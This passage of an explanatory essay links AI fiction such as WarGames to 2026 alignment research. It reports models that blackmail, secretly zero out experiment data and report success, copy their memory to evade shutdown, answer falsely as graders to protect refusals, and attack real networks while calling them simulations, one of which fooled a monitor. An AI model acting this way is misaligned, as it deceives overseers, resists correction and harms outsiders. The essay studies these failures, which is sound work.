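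Another experiment tried to change the expectations themselves. The researchers trained a model on invented stories in which AIs behave well and on text about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and behave. The AI characters stayed calm in difficult conversations or set sensible limits, and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The experiment measured only blackmail, and the rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of this sort of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

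According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The score means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for later models, because Anthropic trained those two on scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognized the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing it was being tested, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

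### Changing what a model reads

Anthropic worked mainly with models already trained on internet text. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models from scratch so they could change the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added documents about AIs behaving badly to one model's training text and documents about AIs behaving well to the other's. The added documents made up about 1% of the total.

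They then gave the models thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in some questions but not others. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer. The last column shows results for the first set of questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

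| Pretraining text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good-AI documents had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't describe. Removing the discussion of AI also helped, which is fairly direct evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes a model of this kind choose worse answers.

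The results for the bad-AI documents are harder to interpret. These documents raised the first score by only six points and didn't affect the second, and after post-training the model that had read them did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Timing also seems to matter. When the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the first score rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training.

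### How much of this is due to fiction?

Neither study isolates the effect of fiction. Tice and colleagues removed sinister non-human characters, naming HAL 9000 as an example, but they also removed general discussion of AI, including most news and research about it. The documents they added were also a mixture of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Kutasov and colleagues did test stories separately, but only stories about good AIs. Neither group compared two models whose training data differed only in stories about hostile machines, which would be a fair test of the science-fiction explanation. The studies provide even less evidence about any single work, so nobody can yet attribute a model's blackmail attempt to *2001*.

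The results for good stories don't agree either. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 of them to their other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Tice and colleagues tried stories that included a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these did much worse than their documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They suggest that most of a story is plot and scenery, and that their small models may not have been able to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about deceiving developers.

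Even if good stories reliably improved models' behaviour, this would not prove that bad ones had caused the trouble. The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation is probably a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that the model was partly playing a character, and that safety training had attached its good behaviour to the Claude character in particular. It doesn't show where the model learned how the other characters behave.

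The model could have learned this from several other sources. Tice and colleagues point out that pretraining text also includes technical research on AIs that scheme and deceive. Blackmail is also common in novels and news reports about people. A model might not even need an example, because the test supplied a goal, a threat and compromising emails, and it could get from these to blackmail by Omohundro's reasoning about instrumental goals.

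Anthropic's evidence against a fault in post-training is reasonable but limited. On a smaller model, a scaled-down version of post-training reduced misconduct slightly and then stopped helping, which fits the company's view that the behaviour existed before post-training. Tice and colleagues' filtered model gives good support to the broad claim that writing about AI affects how models behave. The narrower claim about science fiction is plausible but still a guess.

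### What models still did in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in simulated workplaces, using models from six developers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research assistant, objected to an experiment that it thought would stop another model from withdrawing consent to being trained. It secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. In a different scenario, several models helped a company founder tamper with records that could have exposed a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. After failing to contact outsiders itself, Claude Opus 4.5 coached a nervous employee to leak a safety problem.

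These figures do not rank the models, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed. A model that breaks the rules to protect another model or warn the public isn't behaving much like an evil computer from fiction, so better stories about AI may not prevent this kind of failure. A model could even learn it from stories with heroic machines. Other behaviour was closer to the fiction. When its operator told it to shut down, Gemini copied its memory to a public website, and after the operator objected it made a secret copy. In a real case, after a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

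One of the experiments comes close to Clarke's logic problem. Developers often use one model to grade another's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues showed models a transcript in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the AI had followed its instructions. The correct answer was no. But they also told the models that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, and they allowed only two answers. Claude Mythos Preview answered falsely 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 82% of the time. When the researchers added the option of declining to answer, which is roughly what HAL lacked, the rate of false answers fell to 4% for Mythos Preview and 27% for Sonnet 4.6.

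## WarGames: a simulated war taken for a real one

In *WarGames*, the military computer WOPR brings the world close to nuclear war because a teenager asks it to play a game, and nobody at NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, realizes that it is playing. Unlike HAL, WOPR has no secret orders, and it has no interest in ruling anyone.

### From the launch keys to the launch codes

The film begins with a surprise drill in which missile officers receive what looks like a genuine order to fire, and more than a fifth of the crews fail to launch. John McKittrick, who runs NORAD's computers, concludes that the government should "take the men out of the loop". The president would still give the order, but WOPR would carry it out. Replacing the officers would strengthen deterrence, which weakens if a fifth of the missiles might not be launched, but it would also remove the last people who can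 stop a mistaken launch.

David Lightman, a high-school student in Seattle, then sets his computer to dial every number in Sunnyvale, California, in search of a games company. One machine answers without identifying itself and offers a list of games from chess to "Global Thermonuclear War". David works out that the password is Joshua, the name of the dead son of the program's designer, Stephen Falken. He picks the war, takes the Soviet side and targets American cities.

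NORAD's warning screens now show Soviet missiles. David soon breaks the connection, but WOPR keeps playing. It adds bombers and submarines, and the officers raise the alert level step by step. Finally the screens show a full Soviet attack. Falken and David persuade the commander, General Beringer, to wait for the first impacts before retaliating. Staff at three bases that should have been destroyed answer the phone, and Beringer calls off the counterattack.

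WOPR hasn't finished its game, so it tries to launch the real missiles by guessing the code. On screen it finds the ten characters one at a time, an odd weakness in a nuclear lock. Ten characters drawn from 36 letters and digits allow about 3.7 quadrillion codes, but a lock that confirms each character separately can be opened in at most 360 guesses.

Nobody dares to cut WOPR's power, because the equipment in the silos would launch the missiles if WOPR went silent, on the assumption that the enemy had destroyed NORAD. People built this fail-deadly design on purpose, unlike the one in *Colossus*.

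### WOPR's mistake and NORAD's

When David asks whether this is a game or real, WOPR replies, "What's the difference?" For WOPR there is none, because it has spent years trying to win simulated wars, and a real war would involve the same moves and the same score. It is much like the war-game machine in Wiener's 1960 warning. WOPR's aim of winning was harmless while it was only a simulator, and became dangerous when McKittrick gave it control of the missiles.

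The officers mistakenly believe the screens. Falken tells Beringer that he is looking at "a computer-enhanced hallucination", but Beringer has no obvious way to check, because WOPR, the computer that simulates wars, also generates the display of what is in the air. The phone calls to the bases help because they don't go through WOPR.

Correcting either mistake would have prevented the false alert. WOPR could have labelled its attack as an exercise if it had been able to tell a game from a war. It could also have gone on playing harmlessly if NORAD had kept its warning displays separate from the game. Beringer's good judgement wasn't enough because by then the launch no longer depended on him. The launch might still have failed if there had been officers in the silos.

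### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD had already confused an exercise with an attack. On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet missile strike appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and the alert ended within minutes. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, explained in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981) that data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system.

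The alarm of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip. NORAD continually sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same form as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the displays at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later.

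In both years people found the error as Beringer does, by checking evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. They had more of this evidence than he does because their sensors still worked independently. After the 1979 alarm NORAD built a separate site for testing its software, which addressed the problem of exercises appearing on live displays. The officers' calm also carried risks. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in a memo later released to the National Security Archive that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence", and complained of complacency about them.

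### What tic-tac-toe can't teach

David and Falken stop WOPR by making it play tic-tac-toe against itself. Every game is a draw. WOPR then runs through its nuclear scenarios, finds no winner in any of them, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

The first half of the lesson is sound, since two players who make no mistakes always draw at tic-tac-toe. But a draw harms neither of them. The table gives illustrative scores for the two sides, with peace, or not playing, scored as zero.

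| Result | Tic-tac-toe | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody plays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Draw | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| First side wins | +1, −1 | −80, −100 |

In tic-tac-toe, one side's gain is the other's loss. A draw is worth as much as not playing, so a long run of draws gives nobody a reason to stop. Each player even has a reason to continue, since the opponent might blunder. In nuclear war, both sides can lose. A draw leaves two ruined countries, and even the winner is far worse off than it was in peacetime.

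WOPR therefore needs a measure of how bad each result is, and a display that reads "WINNER: NONE" doesn't provide one. It has to value the people in the cities, or at least prefer peace to a tie. It also has to take into account that neither side can destroy the other's missiles before they are launched. If one side could, the bottom row might read +10, −100, and attacking might look attractive. A computer can check all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but WOPR can check only the wars on its own list, and a war missing from that list might have a winner.

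Not playing also has to be an option, as it is at the end of the film, when the Soviet attack is imaginary and WOPR would be starting the war. Had the attack been real, neither holding fire nor retaliating would have saved the American cities, so a machine that had learned WOPR's lesson thoroughly might refuse to retaliate. Refusing would be humane, but an enemy who knew about it would have less to fear from attacking first. Deterrence depends on a threat that may be pointless to carry out, which is the problem McKittrick was trying to solve.

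### Reagan's question

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its American release. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016). On 8 June, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and a group of congressmen. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

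After fifteen months of studies and memos, Reagan signed NSDD-145 in September 1984. The directive covered the security of telecommunications and computer systems and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them. Many in Congress disliked having an intelligence agency oversee civilian computers, and a 1987 law gave responsibility for the government's unclassified systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

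The film also affected criminal law. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had entered dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress held hearings, where members watched part of *WarGames*. A House committee report in 1984 called the film a "realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer". Congress passed its first computer-crime statute that year and broadened it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The media scholar Stephanie Ricker Schulte argues in *The WarGames Scenario* (2008) that the film gave journalists and politicians their framework for discussing computer networks as both toys for teenagers and weapons.

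Concern about computer security and computer crime predated the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written about the vulnerability of shared computers in 1967 and then led a Defense Department task force on it. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal computer-crime bill in 1977. Ware also advised the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, telling them that a secure military computer might well have an outside line so that people could work from home at weekends. Reagan's question, prompted by the film, thus brought the government back to a concern that Ware had raised years earlier.

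The film probably affected when the government acted on computer security more than what it did. Experts had already identified the danger, and the Milwaukee case would have embarrassed Congress anyway, but few experts could have got a president to raise computer security at a meeting about missiles. Reagan's directive and the new laws addressed break-ins like David's, but not the risk that a computer would mistake a game for a war or that officers would believe it.

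### Models that were told it was an exercise

In 2026 several AI models attacked the computers of real organizations during security exercises, whereas the victims in the blackmail tests had been fictional. Anthropic described three of these cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. An outside partner had set up the exercises and told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. This was the reverse of the 1979 error, in which test data entered a live system.

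Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that their surroundings were a simulation. By September it had decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now also faulted the models themselves for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

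The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model convinced itself that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realized its error and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It repeatedly stated that nothing was real while publishing harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but generally went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

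WOPR has no means of telling a game from a war, whereas Mythos 5 had good evidence and discounted it. The label "simulation" is therefore a poor safeguard, since a model trying to finish its task can use it as an excuse. The excuse can also mislead an overseer, much as WOPR's screens misled NORAD's officers. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the harm was simulated.

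Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated. This time they were right, so the figures may not predict how they would act on a real network. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, is also investigating.

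A mistaken belief about internet access can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online when the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also given language models a task close to WOPR's original job. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

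On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Nuclear moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

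At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind made for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic strike, one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and according to Payne's main text the other two cases were accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves, although some of his footnotes describe them as choices. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up.

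GPT-5.2 played very differently when it had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every match against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won six of eight matches. Payne suggests that its training had taught it restraint, which it abandoned when the alternative was certain defeat. A test without a deadline would have made it look much safer.

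The percentages make these results look more like a forecast than they are. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side that gained enough territory won. One side's gain was the other's loss, as in tic-tac-toe, and in some scenarios the players were told that their opportunity might not come again. A model that refused to escalate was likely to lose. The models may have had little aversion to nuclear weapons, but using them also helped a side win under these rules.

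A larger study with a different design, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In roughly half the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose from five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using them most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

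The game's rules can't explain the whole gap between the two studies, because the studies used mostly different models. But Jensen and colleagues also asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent to beat and no territory to win. The advice they got was unstable. When they asked the same question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so an official who asked again might get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

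### Who may launch

No government proposes to let a language model launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for human control of all relevant weapons systems, with people bearing ultimate responsibility. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop, in all cases, for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

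The word "informing" matters because the joint statement with China covers only the decision. Beringer has a decision to make for most of *WarGames*, but everything he knows comes from WOPR. A promise about informing the president at least covers the warning screens, although it doesn't specify what the human in that part of the loop must do. If that person merely passes on the computer's conclusion, the president is no better off than Beringer.

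Daryl Kimball makes a similar argument in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He thinks the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but not enough, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Leaders under stress are especially prone to it, and AI may also leave them less time to think. Kimball wants a formal commitment from the nuclear powers, and technical talks on automatic barriers to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would give a commander in Beringer's position more time to telephone the bases.

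Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unlike the 2024 statement, this extends beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean making the decision or only watching a screen. Neither government had explained how the agreement would work when Udinmwen reported on it (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

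*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have readily disowned the idea of an algorithm that launches missiles by itself but have not formally renounced it. Older nuclear agreements are also in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and in May the five-yearly conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text. The paper nevertheless argues that AI may be one of the more promising subjects for a new nuclear agreement, because governments are worried about it and militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for the rules to keep up.
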